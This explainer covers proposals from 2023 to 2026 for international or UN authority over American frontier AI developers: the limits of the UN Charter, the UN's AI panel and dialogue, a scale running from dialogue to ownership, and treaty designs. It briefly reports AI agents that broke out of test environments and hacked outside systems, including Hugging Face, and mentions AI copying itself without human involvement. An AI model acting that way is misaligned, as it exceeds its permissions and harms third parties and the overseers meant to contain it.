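# Proposals to place American AI companies under United Nations control, and the objections to them

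## What would United Nations control of an American AI company mean?

United Nations control of an American AI company would mean that a UN body had binding power over what the company may train, release or own. No UN body has that power now. The idea became a political dispute in 2026, when heads of government, scientists and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called for international controls on the most capable AI systems. President Donald Trump responded in a speech to the UN, saying the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control", The Irish Times reported.

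Most people who want international action on AI are asking for much less than control in this sense. They want shared testing standards, accident reporting, or some form of inspection. A decisive objection to a UN takeover of a company may not apply to a UN testing standard.

### The companies, and the law they answer to

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023) notes that "frontier" has no consistent definition and no agreed measure. One stand-in is compute, the amount of processing work that goes into training a model. Compute can be counted, and larger models tend to be more capable, though the paper warns that better algorithms could weaken the link between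 compute and capability.

They also listed the dominance of a few American firms as an obstacle to international regulation. Two years later, *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%.

American law applies directly to these companies because they have their headquarters in the United States. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) reports that in 2026 an export-control suspension took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department authorised its release to roughly a hundred American institutions. The White House made both decisions, and European officials complained publicly about depending on them.

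Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models before release, but so far only under voluntary agreements with the developers. Accascina complains that only two of the UN's 193 members get this assurance.

### What the UN can and cannot order

The Charter of the United Nations, the organisation's founding treaty, fixes what each of its organs may do.

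Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. Under Article 10, the Assembly may discuss anything within the Charter's scope and make recommendations. Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025) describes its decisions as "generally non-binding", though with political and moral weight. It does decide some internal UN matters, such as the budget. But if it voted 192 to 1 that no company may train a model above a certain size, the vote would bind neither the United States nor its AI companies. The Assembly can also create subsidiary organs, but it can hardly give them power over states that it lacks itself.

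Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, every UN member has agreed to carry out the decisions of the fifteen-member Security Council. To use its strongest powers, the Council must first determine under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists. It may then order measures under Article 41, up to a complete interruption of economic relations. The Charter generally keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but it makes an exception for these enforcement measures. In theory, the Council could therefore find that training a certain kind of model threatens the peace, and could then order states to stop such training on their territory.

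The United States could veto a Security Council order aimed at its own companies. The United Nations' *Voting System* explains that a substantive decision needs nine votes and that a negative vote from the United States, China, Russia, France or the United Kingdom defeats it, though an abstention does not. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council acts under the Charter's chapter on peaceful settlement, but not when it acts under the enforcement chapter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Security Council* counts ninety-five US vetoes up to August 2026. After a veto, the General Assembly may take up the matter under a 1950 resolution known as "Uniting for peace", but it can still only make recommendations, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*.

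Even if the Security Council passed an order, Article 48 of the UN Charter would leave it to member states to carry out. The order would affect a company in San Francisco only after the American government had turned it into domestic rules.

The remaining option is control by a UN agency. The UN's specialised agencies are independent international organisations with their own leadership and budgets, and a founding agreement between states defines each one's responsibilities. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, sets international rules on air navigation because states gave it that job. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957, has staff working inside nuclear facilities, and Accascina attributes their presence to countries having signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. AI has no such treaty. Article 59 of the Charter lets the UN start negotiations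 to create a new agency, but the states concerned would still have to agree on one, and a state that didn't join would have no obligations to it.

Legal power aside, the UN lacks the technical staff to control an AI company. Accascina writes that no multilateral body has staff who can examine a laboratory's work. In 2023, Hausenloy and Dennis cited the same weakness in arguing that a UN institution for AI should build norms and consensus and leave technical regulation alone for the time being. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Barbados in November 2026 that power is moving from states to a small number of companies and people, and that institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, are "today not adequately equipped" for this shift, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

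### The two UN bodies on AI

The UN has two bodies devoted to AI, a scientific panel and an annual meeting. The General Assembly established both through Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They synthesise existing research into one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel has no right to demand a company's records or to test its models.

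The UN scientific panel, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel said that governments need evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Bengio added that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. No government or company has to act on these warnings.

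The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days, open to governments, companies, academics and campaigners. The first took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 and drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), which reviewed the statements delegations submitted and found little common ground. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules grounded in human rights law, whereas the statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Delegations often called for some coordination but said very little about which forum should keep AI development from endangering peace or security. *Dialogue as Governance* saw a real chance of commitments only on access to the technology.

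The Dialogue produces a summary by its two co-chairs. The first summary recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3–4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, have the slightly harder task of holding talks among governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities. These are meant to inform a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy. The Assembly may also decide at that review whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

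The resolution gives neither the panel nor the Dialogue any power to instruct, inspect or penalise companies or anyone else, and both must confine their work to non-military AI.

### Why the question came up in 2026

In 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and Guterres supported the idea. According to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the search for a single global institution had faded within a year, and many experts expected a patchwork of overlapping bodies.

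Then AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into outside systems while their developers were testing them. When the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg asked the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, why the UN and Barbados had called a special summit on AI safety for November 2026, Gill gave these incidents as the "backstory". Models had hacked into websites, he said, and had taken actions out of line with the goals that people had given them. In the same interview, Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Gill said that 135 countries had brought up AI in their General Assembly speeches that September, against close to 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. (A speech that mentions AI need not ask for controls, so this is a measure of attention only.)

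On 23 September 2026, OpenAI chief Sam Altman and Anthropic chief Dario Amodei spoke to the Security Council, and Amodei asked for "common global standards for testing AI models", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

### Six steps from talk to ownership

People who call for a "global AI agency" often mean different things. Nabil pointed out in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that the British prime minister Rishi Sunak had wanted something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which does research, while Altman had wanted something like the IAEA, which inspects other people's facilities. It helps to sort proposals by how much control over its own decisions a company would lose.

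| Step | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dialogue | Governments and companies talk, and nobody takes on a duty | The Global Dialogue in Geneva |
| 2. Common standards | States agree on how companies should build or test models | International rules on air navigation |
| 3. Incident reporting | Companies or states tell others about dangerous failures | The US–China hotline for high-risk AI incidents, a product of the September 2026 summit |
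| 4. Inspection | Outside officials examine sites, records or models | IAEA staff inside nuclear facilities |
| 5. Licensing | A company needs permission before it trains or releases a model | The Commerce Department's partial release of Anthropic's model (a national case) |
| 6. Ownership or operation | An authority owns the company or runs its work | The Baruch Plan of 1946 for nuclear technology |

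UN control in the strict sense begins at step 5, if a UN body gives the permission. Through step 4, the company and its own government still decide what to train and release, although inspection can be a serious intrusion.

Proposals don't always fit a single step. More than 20 national leaders asked in September 2026 for mandatory, independent safety tests before companies deploy new models. If the tester only publishes the result, that is a standard with some inspection. If a failed test stops the release, it amounts to licensing. Guterres's request at the Barbados summit is similarly ambiguous. He asked states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The details in WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as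 risks outpace safeguards* (2026) are mild: comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents. Those belong to steps 2 and 3, but "oversight" could mean anything from an annual report to on-site inspectors.

The scale also doesn't specify who would hold the power. A UN agency, a small group of states or a single government could each run an inspection scheme, and each would face different objections. In May 2026, The Express Tribune (2026) reported that OpenAI had backed a global body that the United States would lead and China would join. Such a body would be an international authority, but it would not amount to UN control.

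### Has anyone asked for the last step?

Limited searches found no government, company or scientists' letter that asks the UN to own or run an AI company. Three more searches, two of the web and one of the news, found no such proposal from anyone. This is weak evidence that none exists. The three searches left out academic preprints, where someone may well have made the case.

The proposal closest to UN control of an American AI company is *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a plan on an advocate's website for a new international laboratory. It draws inspiration from the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to the UN to bring nuclear research and development under one international organisation. A companion piece, *Building a Democratic Global Governance of AI Through a Public-Private Consortium*, claims that Google DeepMind's chief executive expects the governance of leading laboratories to merge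 into "a UN-like organization" as they approach human-level AI. That claim is an advocate's paraphrase of a video clip, and even if it is accurate, it describes a prediction rather than a request. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* also proposes a new developer, which several countries would share. Neither the laboratory nor the shared developer would take over an existing American firm.

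The proposals to take over existing firms call for national ownership. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders means the American public. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories if they fail financially. Ackerman (2026) also calls for nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

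The word "control", then, often comes from objectors. Trump used it days before his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The press uses it too. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) ran under a headline in which the company chiefs beg the UN to "please control the AI technology we created". Amodei asked that day for global testing standards, which are step 2.

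## Who has asked for international authority over AI developers, and what powers did they ask for?

OpenAI's leaders made the best-known early request, and it was stronger than most of what people have asked for since. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, a post about AI systems far more capable than human experts. They thought the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute. This international authority could inspect the project's systems, require audits, test whether the developer met safety standards, and restrict how widely it deployed a model. Inspection and audits are step 4 on the six-step scale from dialogue to ownership. Restricting deployment is step 5, because a company that may release a model only as far as an authority allows in effect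 needs a license.

The three founders didn't say whether this authority would belong to the UN. The comparison with the IAEA leaves this unclear, because the IAEA reports to the General Assembly and the Security Council but has its own statute, member states and governing board.

Secretary-General António Guterres said in June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. He could appoint advisers on his own, and that autumn he set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI.

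The advisers' final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training officials and researchers, a global fund, a framework for data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. The advisers considered an international agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, but declined to recommend it for the time being. They wrote that states might need one if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Their recommendations therefore stopped at step 2, well short of what OpenAI's founders had suggested sixteen months earlier. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in 2025.

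### Other calls in 2024 and 2025

By July 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, Altman was instead calling for a coalition of governments, led by the United States, that would keep its lead in AI over authoritarian governments. The coalition would tighten security and build many more data centres and power plants. He warned that if authoritarian states took the lead, they could force companies in the United States and elsewhere to share user data. The reported measures gave nobody authority over AI developers.

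A group of scientists went much further that September. They wanted each country to set up an authority to respond to AI incidents and risks within its borders, and these authorities to cooperate. In the long term, according to Fortune (2024), they also wanted a new international body that would prevent the development of dangerous models, which is a step 5 power. They proposed starting with the national authorities, and they didn't place the international body in the UN.

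The 200 or so experts and former politicians behind the "AI red lines" appeal of September 2025 wanted international prohibitions on the most dangerous uses of AI and on certain behaviours, such as a system copying itself without human involvement. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* describes a possible path: countries draft the red lines, scientists publish standards that others can check, global forums endorse them, and states eventually negotiate a binding treaty. Such a treaty doesn't fit neatly on the six-step scale, because it would ban some systems outright but leave companies free to build all others, and it might not need a permanent authority. Researchers have also drafted stricter agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would halt dangerous advances in capability.

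### OpenAI's American-led body, May 2026

In early 2026, Altman returned to the nuclear comparison in a keynote at the AI summit in India. He suggested that the world may need coordination similar to the IAEA to manage AI risks, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Keynote-Sam Altman*.

In May, hours before Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told reporters that the company would support a global governance body led by the United States, with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Lehane, too, likened it to the IAEA, which he said sets global safety standards. He said one way to build the body would be to connect the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation with the AI safety institutes that other countries are creating.

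These two descriptions imply different amounts of power. IAEA inspectors have rights under treaties, whereas the American centre and its British counterpart test frontier models with the developers' permission. Linking such institutes would produce shared test methods, which is step 2, and perhaps shared results. It would reach step 4 only if the members also gave the network a right of access that several of them lack at home. Lehane did want compulsory evaluation, but under American law, with the international body coordinating. OpenAI had asked the United States to require that government researchers evaluate the most advanced models, so that they could test them in a classified setting. Under either description, the international body would not be a UN body.

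The following month Altman told the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, that OpenAI was "an American company" and that US law would govern it, although it recognised the sovereignty of the other democracies in the room, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). In an essay that editorji's *AI risks are here, time for tough rules* covered, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on democracies to form a coalition that would secure AI supply chains, coordinate on risks and share benefits. Of these proposals, only Lehane's includes China.

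In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, employees of the frontier developers wrote their own letter. It called for international coordination in building tools that would make a slowdown possible. According to experts cited in Fortune (2026), people inside the companies want governments to act because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to a less careful rival. The experts reason that a neutral party therefore has to verify that all the companies are slowing down at the same time. That requires inspection of some kind, though not necessarily by the UN.

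### The Norwegian and Finnish call, 21 September 2026

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, made the request backed by the most governments, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 first signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission. Most are heads of state or government, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also signed.

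The title includes the word "control", but in the text it means human control over AI. The leaders make three requests about the companies, each addressed to a different party.

The leaders ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. This combines a standard with a form of inspection. The leaders don't say who would make the tests mandatory. Only a government can oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to test its models, and it would have to be the American government or the government of a country where the company wants to sell. The leaders also don't say whether a model that fails could still go on sale, so the test could be a licensing requirement or something milder.

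They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents (steps 2 and 3). They also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, a matter of fairness that the American proposals mostly leave out.

Finally, they ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together once AI models reach certain levels of capability. This wording is cautious, since states can "explore" an institution without committing to create one. To "enable" verification could mean sending inspectors or publishing test methods for national institutes to apply. Convening states is the dialogue already requested in step 1, though it would be new for that dialogue to start automatically when somebody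 builds a sufficiently capable model. Støre himself compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), which suggests that he has inspectors in mind, but the wording his co-signatories agreed to is vaguer.

Some press accounts made the proposal sound stronger than it is. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, a Swiss report, said the institution would set binding standards and carry out checks. The proposal's text does not use the word "binding" or call for the institution itself to carry out checks. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) is more careful, noting that the call has no legal force, creates no agency and sets no threshold, so governments would have to negotiate all of that. It describes the institution as "under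 the UN framework", which is a reasonable reading because the request goes to UN member states, but the leaders left room for a separate organisation.

None of the five countries with a veto in the Security Council was among the first signatories. Guterres welcomed the call. On 22 September he urged the General Assembly to work towards a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", as The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* reports. He also asked the countries at the forefront of AI to share information about emerging risks and cooperate on testing.

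The German digital-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch objected that the leaders were too timid. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He argued that the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against computer intrusion, and by making developers liable. In his view, prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end the irresponsible behaviour. He may be too confident about that, but his point about time is strong, because the call sets no deadline for exploring the institution, let alone opening it.

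### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked of the UN, September 2026

OpenAI published its own proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on the same day as the Norwegian and Finnish call. The company asks for a mechanism to fit national and international standards together, and for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols. It says the United States should lead.

Much of OpenAI's proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research needed to build their successors. OpenAI says that a fully autonomous version isn't happening today and that nobody should pursue one unless they can do so safely and under human control, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI calls on US to lead efforts for global frontier AI standards*. The standards would cover how to measure progress towards self-improvement, how humans should oversee automated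 research, and how serious an incident must be before a developer reports it. Safety institutes would do the technical work through networks that already connect countries such as India, Japan, Britain, France and South Korea.

OpenAI also said its standards would not automatically create licensing, mandatory review before release or any requirement for approval, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports. In 2023 the company's founders had imagined an authority that could restrict deployment. Three years later OpenAI was asking for steps 2 and 3 and carefully distinguishing them from step 5. The word "automatically" leaves a government free to add licensing later, but OpenAI wasn't asking for it.

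Two days later, on 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council at a meeting France convened. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

Altman warned that humans could lose control of the future to AI, or that AI could concentrate power in too few hands. He said no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. This last principle is stricter than anything in OpenAI's written proposal. If an outside authority judged that case, companies would in effect need a license to train a model, which is an earlier and more intrusive requirement than a license to release one. Altman did not name such an authority.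 He said the companies should meet the standard, and that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again.

Altman's specific requests were milder. He wanted common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for "accurate and speedy incident reporting" (OpenAI's transcript, quoted in Pearl, 2026, *Altman and Amodei Performed Their Stop-Us-From-Murdering-the-World Routine for the UN*). Governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts would have secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities and threats. He wanted the standards to suit developers of both open and closed models and not to lock in the advantage of companies that are already ahead.

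He was emphatic but general about who should decide. He said the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone", and ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted them shaped by democratic processes and "governments accountable to the people that they serve". An American senator could agree with all of this and still oppose any role for the UN, many of whose members do not have governments that fit that description.

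Speaking by video, Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*. He argued that the risks of misuse and loss of control were serious enough for the Council itself, not only for economy or technology ministries. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) also lists requests for common standards for testing models, stronger evaluation and verification systems, and international mechanisms for reporting serious incidents.

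Verification could be more intrusive than the ban, which on its own would restrict what people do with a model but not its training or release. ABC News reports that Amodei wanted the world to work out how to verify what models are capable of, and an outsider can hardly do that without access to the model. He was asking for step 4 if he meant access by foreign or international officials, but for step 2 if he meant that each country should test its own companies' models by a common method and publish the results.

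The press accounts don't have either man asking the Council to use its power to bind states. They brought requests for agreement to the one UN organ that can give orders. Yoshua Bengio, who spoke before them, was blunter, and Yeni Şafak reports that he urged governments to establish binding international frameworks instead of relying on the companies to regulate themselves. He told the Council not to accept the companies' claim that a race traps them. (Critics have other suspicions about why the chiefs of two leading companies would ask for rules.)

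Several governments responded at the meeting. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said Britain would look for a single set of global standards when it leads the G20, a forum of large economies, in 2027. French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot said the international community must regulate AI as it once regulated the atom. Britain and France, two veto powers absent from the Norwegian and Finnish list, therefore also want common rules, although Britain chose a forum outside the UN. China's ambassador backed a global framework based on consensus. Michael Kratsios, representing the United States, wanted each government to build its own expertise and to limit cooperation to sharing best practices, which is step 1.

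*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, as saying, "The U.N. is not in the driver's seat," though he added that nobody had excluded it yet.

### Singapore, Canada and the scientists' letter

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a larger role for the UN than the company chiefs had. According to The Irish Times, he told the General Assembly on 27 September that the UN should consider treating AI as it had treated climate change, and explore "the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards". A framework convention is a deliberately general treaty that sets out aims and creates a regular meeting of the parties and perhaps a secretariat. It leaves stricter duties to later agreements, which each state can join or refuse. The 1992 climate convention, for example, set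 no binding emission target for any particular country, and the Kyoto Protocol added such targets five years later.

A convention on AI would therefore probably start near step 2 and could move to higher steps later. Balakrishnan also thought the world might need an institution that sets technical standards for AI, as existing bodies do in other domains. He argued for the UN because no other top-level institution includes every state. The drawback is that the UN route is slow, for the reason Spielkamp gave.

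Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, floated an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing, model evaluation and model release, and would have a system for reporting incidents, according to Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Regulating release is step 5. But the name recalls the Financial Stability Board, through which the G20 countries coordinate their financial regulators, and that board only makes recommendations. If Solomon has it in mind as a model, his board would write rules about release and national governments would decide whether to apply them, which would be step 2. Riehl doesn't report a link to the UN.

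The most specific request came from about 400 scientists in 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who published an open letter on 13 October. They were responding to the summer's break-ins, in which models under test had got out of environments that were supposed to isolate them. CNA reports that the scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards, meaning rules on how developers must isolate models capable of cyberattacks. The body would also keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public so that others could learn from the failures.

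They added that frontier models should at first be "air-gapped", with no connection to outside networks, and kept under independent oversight. They said that voluntary commitments are not enough, and that developers should adopt strict containment at once while governments work on a formal regime.

Developers would not need the proposed body's permission to train or release anything, although the headline on Riehl's report calls it an "international AI regulator". The standards and the registry are steps 2 and 3, and independent oversight might add inspection. A developer could meet the standards and still build whatever it liked. I think most readers would agree that this narrowness is an advantage in at least one respect, because people who disagree about the larger danger can support the proposal. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has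 argued that the incidents mainly show failures of engineering, but containment standards would be a sensible answer to those failures too.

Later in the autumn, the requests began to overlap with pledges. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies promised in a Paris declaration to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents. In a further post, OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and said developers should have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before continuing, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). That source is an AI-assisted summary, so it is weak evidence for the details. According to the summary, OpenAI did not specify where the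 thresholds would lie or how a developer would pass them. The proposal could amount to a common standard or something close to licensing, depending on who judges whether a developer has passed.

### How far the proposals fall short of UN control

The table gives the highest step that each proposal reaches on a fair reading.

| Proposer | Date | Powers sought | A UN body? | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
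| OpenAI's founders | May 2023 | Inspection, audits, limits on deployment | Not specified | 5 |
| UN High-level Advisory Body | September 2024 | Scientific panel, dialogue, standards exchange | Yes | 2 |
| Scientists' statement | September 2024 | National authorities, later a body to prevent dangerous models | Not specified | 5, in the long term |
| "Red lines" signatories | September 2025 | Bans on certain uses and behaviours, perhaps by treaty | Not specified | A ban, off the scale |
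| OpenAI (Lehane) | May 2026 | Safety standards, linked safety institutes | No, US-led | 2, perhaps 4 |
| Støre, Stubb and other leaders | 21 September 2026 | Mandatory testing, incident reports, exploring an institution | Possibly | 4 |
| OpenAI's standards proposal | 21 September 2026 | Common measurements, incident reports | No, US-led | 3 |
| Altman at the Security Council | 23 September 2026 | Testing standards, incident reports, secure channels | Not specified | 3, perhaps 4 |
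| Amodei at the Security Council | 23 September 2026 | Bioweapons ban, testing standards, verification, incident reports | Not specified | 3, perhaps 4 |
| Singapore (Balakrishnan) | 27 September 2026 | Framework convention, technical standards | Yes | 2 at first |
| Canada (Solomon) | September 2026 | Rules on testing, evaluation and release | Not specified | 5, or 2 if advisory |
| About 400 scientists | 13 October 2026 | Containment standards, incident registry, oversight | Not specified | 3, perhaps 4 |

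None of the twelve proposals is for UN control in the strict sense. Three reach step 5, but their proposers don't say that the UN should hold the power. The two proposals that clearly belong to the UN stop at step 2. No proposer in the table asks for step 6.

A critic could reply that institutions grow, and that a licensing agency would begin with wording like "explore creating". The climate comparison gives this some support, since a framework convention is designed to let states add duties later, but each addition would need fresh consent from the states it binds. The Norwegian and Finnish call is the most relevant to this concern because it combines mandatory tests, an institution and the support of 20 countries. It would become UN control if its signatories also decided that a failed test blocks release and that a UN body runs the test, but they have not decided either.

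### Which would bind American companies if the United States stayed out?

None of the proposals would directly place American AI companies under United Nations control. A convention or agency that the United States refused to join would have no authority over a company in San Francisco, even if every other country joined, and the United States could veto any Security Council order.

Other governments could still regulate the companies through their own laws. A country that accepted common testing standards could require any company selling AI there to meet them, wherever it is based. The European Union is the obvious candidate because American developers want access to its market and it already has an AI law. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that this law was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

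Rules tied to sales, however, would struggle to cover a model that its developer only trains, tests or uses inside the United States. OpenAI's agents recently broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer could have bought the model. Laws against computer intrusion cover a break-in, as Spielkamp pointed out, but only after it has happened.

Companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic could also choose to follow the scientists' containment standards or send reports to a foreign registry without waiting for Congress. The Paris declaration relies on voluntary promises of this kind, which last only as long as the company wants to keep them and Washington allows it to. The American government for a time blocked its developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, and lifted the block only on 11 October, even though Britain is a close ally and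 its institute tests only models that developers hand over voluntarily. Inspectors from an international authority that the United States had refused to join could expect no better treatment.

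## How would an international authority over AI developers work?

The leaders and company chiefs who called for an international authority in 2026 left most of its rules for later negotiators to write. Researchers have proposed more specific designs, which differ on who may approve a very large training run. One gives that power to the company's own government, and another to a council of the United States and China. A third allows such runs only at a single international laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists many other designs.

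All three designs suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), counting every calculation in a training run. Today's frontier models use far more. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had exceeded the threshold by mid-2025.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each country to regulate its own companies. They borrow the idea from aviation, shipping and finance. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, assesses how well countries prevent money laundering and lists those with weak defences. (Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft.)

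The organisation would write minimum standards with national regulators, companies and academics, and member countries would put them into their own law. The organisation's officials would then check whether each country's law meets the standards and whether its regulator can enforce them, and would certify the countries that pass.

The standards could require three kinds of license, all issued by the national regulator. A company would need one to train or release a model above 10²⁴ FLOP, and another to operate as a large AI developer. A data centre with more than about 1,000 high-end chips would need its own license. It could not supply computing power to an unlicensed company, which would therefore have trouble finding machines to use.

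Trager and colleagues leave the make-up of the governing board fairly open, but they want seats for technical experts, civil society, countries with leading AI industries and countries without them. The leading countries might hold reserved seats, as the most advanced nuclear states do on the IAEA's board. They list weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus as ways to keep powerful states involved but don't choose between them, so it is unclear whether other members could outvote the United States on a standard. If they did, the vote would not bind any American company, but the United States would have to change its laws or risk losing its certificate.

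Members would refuse to import products that incorporate AI from countries without a certificate, and might also stop selling those countries specialised chips. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, distinguishes a basic version, in which each member chooses whether to impose these restrictions, from a strong version, in which a country must write them into its law before it can get a certificate. The strong version would make punishment the default, so governments would need political will to avoid punishing a rule-breaker, rather than to punish one as they normally do. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key country left, others might abandon the strong version or the whole system.

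These penalties would work better against a small country than against the United States. To punish Washington, members would have to give up products that depend on American AI, and software is harder to stop at a border than aircraft. Members would have some leverage over hardware. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them. But Taiwan seems very unlikely to join a chip embargo against the country it relies on for its defence.

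The design also assumes that countries have their own licensing systems. Trager and colleagues expected in 2023 that leading AI countries would soon introduce licensing or something close to it. American testing was still voluntary in 2026, so the organisation would have had no American licensing system to certify.

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack exclude military and intelligence systems from the plan and expect them to need different rules. They also think just a few major countries could start the organisation and use the trade restrictions to attract others.

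### A treaty that caps training

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence until it is safe, which they say could take decades. Their draft agreement of November 2025 has fifteen articles and borrows heavily from arms-control treaties. It defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it, so the draft limits the computing work, chips and research that go into AI development.

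| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
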